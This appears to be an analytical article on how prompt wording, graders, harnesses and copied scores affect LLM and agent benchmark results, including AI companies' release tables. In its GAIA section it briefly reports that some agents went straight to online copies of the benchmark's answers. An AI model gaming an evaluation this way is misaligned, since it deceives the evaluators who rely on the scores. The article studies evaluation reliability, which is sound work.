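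Even when the upper limit is high, the answer may change little, and the approximation is reliable only when the distance is small. Liu and Chu found more direct evidence when they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which consistently made the model less sensitive to wording. None of their models had more than four billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in the much larger models that top agent leaderboards.

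### Rewriting the questions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote the benchmark questions rather than the instructions around them. They tested 23 models on MMLU; SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a passage; and AMEGA, a set of clinical cases scored out of 50. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to produce two new versions of each benchmark. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed only the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

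| Benchmark | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, sentence structure | Ranking agreement, synonyms | Ranking agreement, sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 of 50 | 0.54 of 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Ranking agreement here is Kendall's τ between the original and new order of the models. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that two or three pairs swapped order, and a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 did.

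The synonyms did not always preserve the meaning. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more important for survival than others. The correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", is the name of his theory, but the rewritten version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". Kostić and colleagues had told the rewriting model to keep technical terms. Even a student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the new answer, so some of the 7.7-point loss comes from worse questions. Changes in sentence structure are a better test of the effect of wording, and they lowered scores less on every benchmark.

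The MMLU results also show that rewording can change scores a lot and still leave the comparison between models almost unchanged. The synonyms lowered the scores of all 18 models that started above 60% by 7.6 to 10.2 points, so most of the effect cancels when every model gets the same version. On SQuAD, the average loss was smaller but the order changed more. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place with the synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th with the new sentence structures. Several models scored within a point or two of GPT-4.1-Nano, so small differences in their losses were enough to change their order.

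### How much of the effect comes from grading?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that models depend on wording much less than such experiments suggest, and that rigid scoring methods produce much of the apparent sensitivity. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates for each benchmark by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates differed in their instructions, option labels and how they asked for the answer.

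Hua and colleagues use two measures of prompt sensitivity. One is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the 12 templates:

s(m) = standard deviation of accuracy(m, p₁), ..., accuracy(m, p₁₂)

The other is the stability of the ranking. They rank the models under each template and compare every pair of templates using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (K × (K² − 1))

Here *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Like Kendall's τ, ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical. ρ is then averaged over all 66 pairs of templates. The standard deviation and ρ can disagree. If one template lowers every model's score by ten points, the standard deviation rises but ρ stays at 1. If the models are all within a point of each other, tiny changes in score can reorder them, which lowers ρ while the standard deviation stays small.

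They graded the answers in two ways, first with each benchmark's usual automatic method and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge of whether the answer matched the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings also became more stable:

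| Benchmark | ρ, usual method | ρ, judge, same models | ρ, judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

This is strong evidence against taking the older figures at face value, but it applies less to agent benchmarks than it seems to. In the first three rows, the usual method is log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options instead of reading a written answer. Agent benchmarks such as GAIA can't use this method because the agent has to write an answer or act. Only the last two rows compare the judge with a program that reads text. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the usual program counts the words that the answer shares with the reference, and the judge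 made the ranking much steadier. (Hua and colleagues give 0.40 instead of 0.59 for the usual method elsewhere in the paper.) The program for MATH already simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, so the judge added almost nothing. A careful program can evidently do as well as a judge when answers have a standard form.

The last column also makes the rankings look more stable than they are among similar models. On ARC-Challenge, the three commercial models averaged between 94% and 96%, while the four open ones averaged between 83% and 90%. An ordinary change of template won't mix the two groups, so adding the commercial models raises the correlation however the order of the open ones changes. On GPQA Diamond, the four open models still had a correlation of only 0.50 with the judge. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four gives a correlation of 0.8.

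The judge can also add to the variation in scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it graded its own answers, the highest of the seven models, but only 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini graded them. The other six models had standard deviations of about one point or less with either judge.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same verdict under every template. The other 27% were marked right under some templates and wrong under others, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. The average score can therefore stay steady while many answers change, as long as about as many become right as become wrong.

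### What 198 questions can show

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, which makes small prompt effects hard to detect. Epoch AI compared how four software libraries run it and found four different prompts. One includes an instruction to think step by step, another fixes the form of the last line, and another simply calls for the letter of the answer. In OpenAI's simple-evals library, the system prompt also depends on the model. Older GPT models get one sentence ("You are a helpful assistant."), Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet get a long system prompt, and reasoning models get none. The default *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, ranges from 0 to 1 across the libraries.

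Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, at high reasoning effort, with various prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything. Because both prompt and temperature varied, even a range larger than the noise would not show the effect of wording alone.

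The arithmetic shows why six points is too little. If a model has a true accuracy *p* and answers *n* questions, its measured accuracy has a standard error of:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.77 and n = 198, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3.0 points, so a 95% confidence interval around 77% runs from roughly 71% to 83%. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is √2 times as large, or about 4.2 points. A six-point gap is 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance.

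Picking the highest and lowest scores from several settings makes chance differences look bigger. If four equally good settings were each tested on its own random set of 198 questions, the best and worst scores would differ by about six points on average through chance alone.

In practice, though, every prompt gets the same questions. Much of the uncertainty in a single score comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and a hard question is usually hard under both prompts. A *paired* comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at the questions where the result changed. Let *b* be the number that only prompt 1 gets right and *c* the number that only prompt 2 gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately:

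√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that one prompt gets 158 of the 198 questions right (79.8%) and another gets 147 right (74.2%). The difference is 11 questions, but its meaning depends on how many answers changed:

| Right only with prompt 1 | Right only with prompt 2 | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a gap this large with no real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 24 | 3.9 points | About 19% |
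| 16 | 5 | 2.3 points | About 3% |

Both rows have the same pair of scores. In the upper row, almost as many answers changed in one direction as in the other, so luck is a reasonable explanation for the difference in scores. In the lower row, few answers changed and most of the changes favoured prompt 1, which is fairly good evidence of a real effect. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an evaluator publishes only the two percentages.

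The probabilities in this example come from McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results. Kostić and colleagues used it to compare each model's answers to the original and rewritten questions. On SQuAD, changes in sentence structure lowered GPT-4.1-mini's exact-match rate by 2.0 points, from 77.2%. With 1,000 questions, treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference, so the drop would look like noise. Under the paired test, the drop was statistically significant, with a probability below 5%.

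A small sample of questions also makes it hard to identify the best prompt for a model. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts for each of three small open models, once on each of five random samples of questions. The average Spearman correlation between two rankings ranged from 0.28 to 0.76 with 50 questions per sample and from 0.60 to 0.91 with 200, depending on the model and task.

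Samples often disagreed on the best prompt even when the correlation was high. For Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on GSM8K's school math problems, the correlation with 200 questions was 0.91, but two samples chose the same best prompt only 20% of the time. For a small Mistral model on MMLU, five samples of 200 questions each produced a different best prompt. Bad prompts stayed near the bottom, but the good ones scored too close together to separate. An evaluator who looks for the best prompt for each model on a sample this small will often choose one of several good prompts by luck.

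Du and colleagues also report that rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their figures show this only for the Qwen model. For the Mistral and Phi models, rankings were more stable on GSM8K. The experiment doesn't support a general rule about which type of task gives more stable rankings.

### Agents and paraphrased tasks

The experiments so far used questions that a model answers in one go. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents cope with reworded tasks. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA's 165 public questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed a check for errors. Their measure of prompt robustness is a ratio:

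R(prompt) = accuracy with paraphrased tasks / accuracy with the original tasks, with a maximum of 1

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with instructions to imitate how people really type, including abbreviations, missing words and minor typos, while preserving all the information. One original question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, and one paraphrase of it was "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". On τ-bench, the simulated customer also gets a style instruction so that its later messages match the first.

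This changes the task prompt but not the system prompt, so it measures how well an agent copes with different users rather than how much an evaluator's standing instructions matter. The paraphrases also aren't fully equivalent. Another version of the Eiffel Tower question states that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, which does the first two steps for the agent. A paraphrase can also keep all the facts but loosen a format rule, and GAIA's strict grader might then reject a correctly researched answer.

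Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the leading models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. They suggest that the tasks explain the difference. An airline request leads to a small set of valid actions however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question may lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the result.

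Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists robustness scores from 0.66 to 1.00. Multiplying each score by the agent's original accuracy shows roughly what it scored on the paraphrased questions. These six of the 15 agents cover the range:

| Original accuracy | Prompt robustness | Accuracy with paraphrases | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.88 | 69.7% | 9.5 points |
| 73.3% | 0.96 | 70.4% | 2.9 points |
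| 68.5% | 0.77 | 52.7% | 15.8 points |
| 62.8% (GPT-5.5) | 0.91 | 57.1% | 5.7 points |
| 34.4% | 1.00 | 34.4% or more | None |
| 12.9% | 0.66 | 8.5% | 4.4 points |

The agent with the lowest robustness score lost only 4.4 points because its original score was so low. The agent that started at 68.5% lost almost 16 points despite having a better robustness score. The loss in points matters more than the robustness ratio when comparing models. The 68.5% agent beats GPT-5.5 by nearly six points with the original wording but trails it by more than four with the paraphrases. The leading agent's advantage of about six points over the 73.3% agent also disappears with the paraphrases.

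Among the experiments here, these results are the clearest signs of model-prompt interaction in an agent benchmark, and they come from changes that a user might make. But they are estimates from 165 questions, and without question-by-question results it is hard to say how many of the reversals would appear again if the experiment were repeated. The score is also capped at 1, which hides any gains, so the agent with a perfect score may have done better with the paraphrases.

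Leaked answers could produce a similar pattern, because searching for a paraphrased question is less likely to turn up a copy of the benchmark. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that some agents went straight to online copies of GAIA. For the final version of the study, Princeton blocked the common copies and removed the answers from a file that the agents could open. Leaks are therefore a less likely explanation for the remaining losses.

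The τ-bench results are less certain because there are only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5 had a robustness score of 1.00 (Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), and the older GPT-5.2 had 0.87 (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). This isn't clear evidence of improvement, because GPT-5.2's drop from 60.3% to about 52.6% amounts to two tasks.

PentestEval, a benchmark for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), includes a smaller check of the same kind, in which paraphrasing the prompts changed scores by 0.032 on average over 24 comparisons. The typical effect therefore seems small, but the average alone can't show whether one model lost much more than another.

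### Are stronger models less sensitive?

Size alone doesn't seem to make a model's scores more stable. Su and colleagues compared Llama-3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found that the larger one scored higher but was no more stable. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the larger model's scores with the best and worst separators differed by 40 points, compared with 29 for the smaller model.

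Kostić and colleagues found that the effect of model size depended on the benchmark. When words were replaced with synonyms, larger models lost more than smaller ones on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). The MMLU correlation is misleading, however, because the smallest models' scores had almost no room to fall. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7%, about what guessing would score, and dropped by 0.9 points. This small drop isn't evidence of robustness, because a model that mostly guesses will score about the same however the question is worded.

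Newer models appear less sensitive on short questions. Epoch AI thinks prompts typically have only a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests such as GPQA Diamond, though they once mattered more. Its experiment is consistent with that view but can't exclude an effect of a few points. With a suitable grader, Hua and colleagues also found standard deviations of about a point on ARC-Challenge, even for small open models from 2024. Better grading therefore accounts for some of the apparent drop in sensitivity, and comparing old and new sensitivity figures can mislead if the graders differ.

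The trend is weaker for agents, and Rabanser and colleagues describe the latest models' improvement in prompt robustness as modest. Across the 15 agents on GAIA, the correlation between accuracy and prompt robustness is about 0.4, so accuracy explains only about a sixth of the variation in robustness. Four of the five most accurate agents still lost about 6 to 16 points. A high score with the original wording is therefore weak evidence that an agent will score as well with different wording.

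Rabanser and colleagues stopped GAIA tasks after ten minutes and τ-bench tasks after five, so their results don't cover work that lasts for hours. The effect of a prompt change could be larger on longer tasks. If a less clear prompt lowers an agent's chance of completing each step correctly from 99% to 98.5%, its success rate falls by half a percentage point on a one-step task, but from about 61% to 47% on a 50-step task with no chance to recover from an error. Real agents, however, can reread the task, notice a failed test and try again, and a longer run gives them more opportunities to do so. A strong agent may recover completely from a misreading that produces a visible error, but if the misreading leads to a plausible answer to the wrong question, the agent may never notice, even in a very long run.

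## Can the scores in AI companies' release tables be compared?

A company that launches a model usually publishes a table with its own model's scores in one column and its rivals' in the others. The companies' footnotes often show that the models in a row were not tested in the same way, though the layout suggests they were. Normally the company runs its own model under settings it has chosen, then copies the other figures from its rivals' publications or from public leaderboards. Some rows still allow a fair comparison, but to find them a reader has to check who ran each model, with what prompt and harness, on which version of the tasks, and who graded the answers.

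### Where the numbers come from

Anthropic's September 2025 notes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 list the sources of each rival's scores. OpenAI's scores came from its own publications and two leaderboards, and Gemini's came from Google's model page and the same two leaderboards. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the Claude and OpenAI models ran in the Terminus 2 harness, but the Gemini score came from Terminus 1. The gap between Claude and Gemini on that benchmark therefore includes any effect of using different harnesses.

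A year later, the practice was much the same. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that other developers' figures generally come from their published results or from leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and took GPT-5.6 Sol's score from the public leaderboard, where that model ran in OpenAI's Codex.

The release page for OpenAI's leading model of September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, seems to mix sources within the same row. OpenAI doesn't label them, but the figures match those published elsewhere:

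| Model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Score in OpenAI's table | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | OpenAI's own run |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | Anthropic's own run |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | Public leaderboard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | Public leaderboard |

Anthropic reports a score of 42.0% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore scores 11.3 points higher than Fable 5 in OpenAI's table and 13.8 points higher in Anthropic's.

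Companies have good reasons to copy scores. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the Terminal-Bench score of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 because OpenAI hadn't made the model publicly available. A copied score also comes from settings that the rival or an outside tester chose, so nobody can accuse the publisher of handicapping a competitor. But the test conditions then differ, sometimes in ways not described in any footnote.

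The tasks can differ too. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, Anthropic used a revised set of tasks with some fixes of its own. It reran its older models on that set and left GPT-5.6 Sol's cell blank, explaining in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the earlier results weren't directly comparable. OpenAI used a subset of the tasks that works without the internet, and also noted the difference. Claude Opus 5 has a partial-credit score of 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 70.2% in OpenAI's. Fable 5.1's 77.9% in Anthropic's table is 5.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% in OpenAI's, but that gap is about the same as the 5.2-point difference between Opus 5's two scores.

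On BenchCAD, the test of reproducing industrial parts in code, OpenAI copied Anthropic's scores but warned that they reflect three modifications. Anthropic had corrected a typo in the benchmark's system prompt that swapped all four camera positions. It had also changed the grader to accept an equivalent form of output that had caused errors for GPT-5.5, and to read the last block of code in a response instead of the first. Accepting the equivalent output helps a competitor, so a company's corrections don't always favour its own model. The benchmark's maintainers had adopted the first two modifications by the time Anthropic published the card.

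### What Anthropic changed in τ2-bench

In τ2-bench, as in τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added text to the agent's policy in the airline and telecom sections, telling Claude to "better target its known failure modes" under the standard prompt. It also added text to the simulated customer's prompt in the telecom section, because the customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. Two months later, Anthropic reported both kinds of addition again for Claude Opus 4.5.

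Anthropic added an ordinary prompt addendum to the agent's policy. To write it, the company must first have learned how its models fail under the standard prompt. The notes include neither the addendum's text nor a score without it, so readers can't tell how much it raised the score.

Changing the customer's prompt alters the test itself. The customer's messages are the input that the agent has to handle, much like the questions in an exam. In the telecom section, the agent also depends on the customer to carry out troubleshooting steps. If the customer hangs up too early, the agent fails however good its advice was. Roughly:

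measured score = *a* × (1 − *q*)

*a* is the share of conversations in which the agent would succeed with a properly behaved customer, and *q* is the share that the customer ends wrongly. Suppose two equally good agents have *a* = 95%. One is tested with a corrected customer that never hangs up early, and scores 95%. The other is tested with the original customer, which wrongly ends 8% of its conversations, and scores 87.4%. The table would show a 7.6-point gap caused entirely by the difference between the customers.

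If both agents were tested with the original simulated customer, the error would cancel out as long as the customer was equally likely to hang up on either of them. It may not be, because an agent that often asks whether it can help with anything else gives the customer more chances to leave. Repairing the simulated customer is therefore reasonable, but every model in the row then needs to be tested with the repaired version. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 to play the customer, and an evaluator who used a different model would again be giving a slightly different test.

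In the telecom section, Opus 4.5 scored 98.2% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 98.0%. In retail, Opus 4.5 led 88.9% to 85.3%. The summary table's footnotes give no source for Gemini's figures and no description of the simulated customer it faced. The 3.6-point lead in retail could come from a better model, the extra text in Claude's policy, a different simulated customer, or some combination.

The airline section had larger problems. Opus 4.5 lost points there by using the loopholes described earlier, until Anthropic made the policy's wording more explicit. Anthropic made a corrected version of the section that addressed the loopholes and other errors in the tasks and grading, and submitted the fixes to the benchmark's designers.

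| Airline section | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 70% | 63% |
| Corrected | 87.8% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| Change | +17.7 | +7.4 | +14.9 |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were tied, seven points ahead of Opus 4.1. On the corrected tasks, Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by more than ten points, and Opus 4.1 caught up with Sonnet 4.5. All three models come from the same company and had the same kind of addendum, so the errors in the tasks must have obscured a large difference between them. It is unclear how much of the change came from the loopholes, because Anthropic fixed several things at once. Another footnote in the same system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9% instead of 70.1%, without explaining the difference.

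Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models, and left it out of the main rows of its summary table. This is sound advice for the original version, and the corrected version should also be used with some caution. A company that studies its own models' failures will mostly find the errors that affect those models, so errors that lower only Gemini or GPT models' scores could remain.

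### Extra instructions and settings in 2026

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark that fails a correct change if it touches unrelated files. The instructions were to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI said they resemble part of the standing instructions in Codex and that nobody had optimised them for this test.

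GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main version of FrontierCode with the message, which told it to keep its changes small. Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% without such a message, because Anthropic left its brevity instruction out of the reported run. Astra's 2.4-point lead could easily come from its message. GPT-5.6 Sol's 47.5% has no note about an added message, so the improvement between OpenAI's two models may also be partly due to the message. OpenAI printed the whole message, so anyone can test other models with it.

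OpenAI's row for ARC-AGI-3 shows a much larger effect. It gives GPT-6 Astra 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. According to a footnote, GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, tested the model in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its best scores as 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one that uses the provider's own features. With the standard-harness score, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 falls from 69.7 points to 32.5, so more than half of the lead in OpenAI's table came from comparing different harnesses.

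OpenAI had made its case for these settings two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The 7.8% on the leaderboard is for a different set of games, so it shouldn't be used as the baseline for the 38.3%. Both settings are standard in ChatGPT and Codex.

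### When somebody else runs the test

An outside run gives some idea of how much a score depends on the company's setup. For these models, Anthropic's results can be set beside somebody else's:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's run | Outside run | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceAgent, Opus 4.5 | 61.1% | 55.2% (Vals AI) | None given |
| OfficeQA Pro, Fable 5 | 67.1% (as Mythos 5) | 57.9% (Databricks) | Extracted text or page images |
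| Toolathlon, Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 76.2% (leaderboard) | Treatment of empty runs |
| Toolathlon, Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 71.6% (leaderboard) | Treatment of empty runs |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% (leaderboard) | Number of trials |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% (leaderboard) | Number of trials |

FinanceAgent, a set of tasks for an entry-level financial analyst, is the hardest case to explain. Vals AI, the company that created it, averaged eight trials. Anthropic says its own run used the same settings, including reasoning budget and context length, but it scored 5.9 points higher. A second internal run with a longer context scored 61.03%, within 0.05 points of the first, so random variation in Anthropic's runs probably doesn't explain the gap. Something outside the listed settings, such as the tools or the grader, may have differed. Anthropic had avoided this problem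 in the Sonnet 4.5 table by using Vals AI's scores for every model.

By contrast, Anthropic traced the Toolathlon gap to attempts in which the leaderboard's harness produced no record of work, 11 of 324 for Opus 4.8 and 8 of 324 for Sonnet 5. The leaderboard counts these attempts as failures. Excluding them raises its scores to about 78.9% and 73.4%, within about a point of Anthropic's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where both sides used Claude Code, the outside score was lower than the company's for one model and higher for the other. So companies don't always report the higher score, and two careful runs in the same harness can agree to within a few points.

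Scores agree much less closely on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which passes a task only if the work meets every one of dozens of criteria. Fable 5.1 scored 19.1% on 1,235 tasks in Anthropic's own harness. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, got 16.7% on 120 held-out tasks, although the model met a larger share of the individual criteria there (93.3%, against 90.8% in Anthropic's run). Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives only 6.67%. Under this all-or-nothing rule, small differences in tools, tasks or grading can change the score a great deal.

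Vals AI also had to decide how to score tasks that an older Claude model took over after Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score was 85.0% if those tasks counted normally and 79.0% if they all counted as failures. The first figure is closer to what a customer gets, but it credits Fable 5.1 with another model's work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the earlier Fable 5 for the same reason.

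Sometimes the outside tester is a competitor. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical conversations, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.8. Both companies adjusted the scores for length:

| Model | Anthropic's run | OpenAI's run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 60.5% |
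| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

The Claude models rank in the same order in both runs, but their scores are 2.4 to 4.0 points lower in OpenAI's. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.1 would have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.6 points instead of losing by 2.4. The choice of grader may explain much of the gap between the runs. On DRACO, a benchmark for research reports, changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems, according to the paper Anthropic cites. OpenAI's column is better for comparing the two companies' models because one grader scored every model, though a grader from either company could favour the style of that company's models.

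### Is it legitimate to tune for the table?

The best argument for prompt addenda is that customers improve their prompts too. Sadjoli and colleagues made the same argument for tuning every model's prompt. An airline that deployed Claude, for example, would read the conversations that went wrong and add a paragraph to its policy. The argument is even stronger for settings such as retained reasoning, which OpenAI's customers can simply switch on. ARC Prize accepts that it is worth measuring separately how well a model performs with its provider's features.

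This argument doesn't justify changing the simulated customer, since an airline can't change how its real customers behave. That change would have to be defended on the grounds that the original simulated customer was faulty.

Prompt tuning also makes it harder to compare rival companies' models in the same table. Anthropic had good reason to study Claude's failures on τ2-bench and add a paragraph to the prompt to address them, but little reason to do so for Gemini. The same applies to its instruction that Sonnet 4.5 use tools more than 100 times on SWE-bench Verified. Google may have tuned its own prompts just as hard, but readers can't assume the two companies' efforts were equal.

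If Anthropic found the failures in the same tasks that it later scored, part of the gain might also not carry over to new ones. A real airline that writes such a paragraph then receives new requests, so it learns whether the fix works in general. A score on fresh tasks would show whether Anthropic's fix does, but its notes don't give one.

Disclosure is more useful when it is detailed. OpenAI printed the message it used for FrontierCode, so another evaluator can repeat the run or give the same text to Claude. If a footnote mentions an addendum without giving its wording or effect, readers learn only that the score isn't from the standard test. In December 2025, about two weeks after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic added a link in the model's card to a public repository with more detail on the prompts it used.

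### How much is a gap of a few points worth?

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its own models' scores. If OpenAI's score is about as uncertain, the difference has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so chance alone could explain the lead. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%, which would put it three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The two companies' models were therefore close on this test in September 2026, but a reader can't tell from these scores which was better.

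More trials would shrink the random error but not the differences in setup. In the cases above, the treatment of empty runs changed scores by about two or three points, a different run and grader changed them by up to four, and testers' results differed by almost six for unexplained reasons. A five-point lead over a copied score is therefore weak evidence that a model is better, even when both companies publish small error bars. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than 20 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench is much harder to attribute to setup, although results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a change of harness can occasionally shift scores by more than that.

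A small gap between two models' scores is better evidence of a difference when the same tester ran both models than when each company ran its own. For example, OpenAI's table includes an overall index from Artificial Analysis, on which Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 and GPT-6 Astra 61.2. That gap still depends on Artificial Analysis's choice of tasks and prompts.

A row in a release table may not be a fair comparison even when the company that published it comes out behind. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% and Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, a score it copied. OpenAI had no motive to make its own model look worse, but the two companies may have given their models different search tools or checked for leaked answers with different strictness. The row therefore doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 is nearly eight points better.

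## How should a comparison be run and reported?

A tester who runs every model avoids the copied scores that make release tables hard to interpret, but still has to choose a prompt, a harness and a parser. Any of these may accidentally favour one model. A few precautions reduce that risk, and most are inexpensive compared with the agent runs.

### Preparing the prompt

The evaluator should develop the prompt on tasks that won't count toward the score. Otherwise the prompt may include advice that helps only on the scored tasks, which NAAIMES lists among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks for manual experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

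On GAIA, that split would leave at most 50 of the 165 public questions for scoring. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error would be about 6.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the full set. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and writing a shared prompt takes much less tuning than finding the best prompt for each model. Twenty or thirty tasks are probably enough to reveal instructions that models misread, and these tasks can come from another benchmark with the same answer format.

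Evaluators should test draft prompts on several model families. An evaluator who tests drafts only on Claude will fix the ambiguities that cause errors in Claude and leave the ones that cause errors in GPT or Gemini. The final prompt would look neutral but have the same effect as a prompt addendum for one company's models.

The benchmark and the harness each supply part of the prompt, and their instructions may conflict. For example, GAIA's prompt tells the model to finish with "FINAL ANSWER", while a harness with a submit tool requires a function call. The smolagents prompt forbids repeating a call with the same inputs, which could stop an agent from checking again whether a long job has finished. Models may resolve such conflicts differently, which can change the gap between their scores. An evaluator can find the conflicts by printing and reading everything a model receives on a few tasks,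 including the tool descriptions.

A short trial run catches faults that can't be found by reading. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent the same requests to grading models several times to measure how much their verdicts varied. At first, 99.8% of the repeats came back as exact copies, because the service relaying the requests was returning stored responses. Without a log of response identifiers, the graders would have looked perfectly consistent. NAAIMES also advises comparing early results with published scores, to catch a faulty or reduced version of a model.

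After the trial, the evaluator freezes the prompt and gives it a version number. NAAIMES recommends numbers such as 1.0.0, in which the first digit marks a major redesign, the second an adjustment and the third a bug fix. Even a bug fix to a prompt can change scores greatly. CyberMetric's "ANSWER: X" placeholder was a small flaw, but one model lost nearly all its points because of it. The evaluator should therefore rerun every model after any change to the wording.

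### Checking the failures

During the scored run, the evaluator should count each model's format failures separately from its wrong answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much combining the two can distort results. Messing tried five prompts on MMLU, a set of four-option questions. With four of them, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. The fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off early. Counting those responses as wrong answers would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%, making the models seem extremely sensitive to wording when the problem was a missing format instruction.

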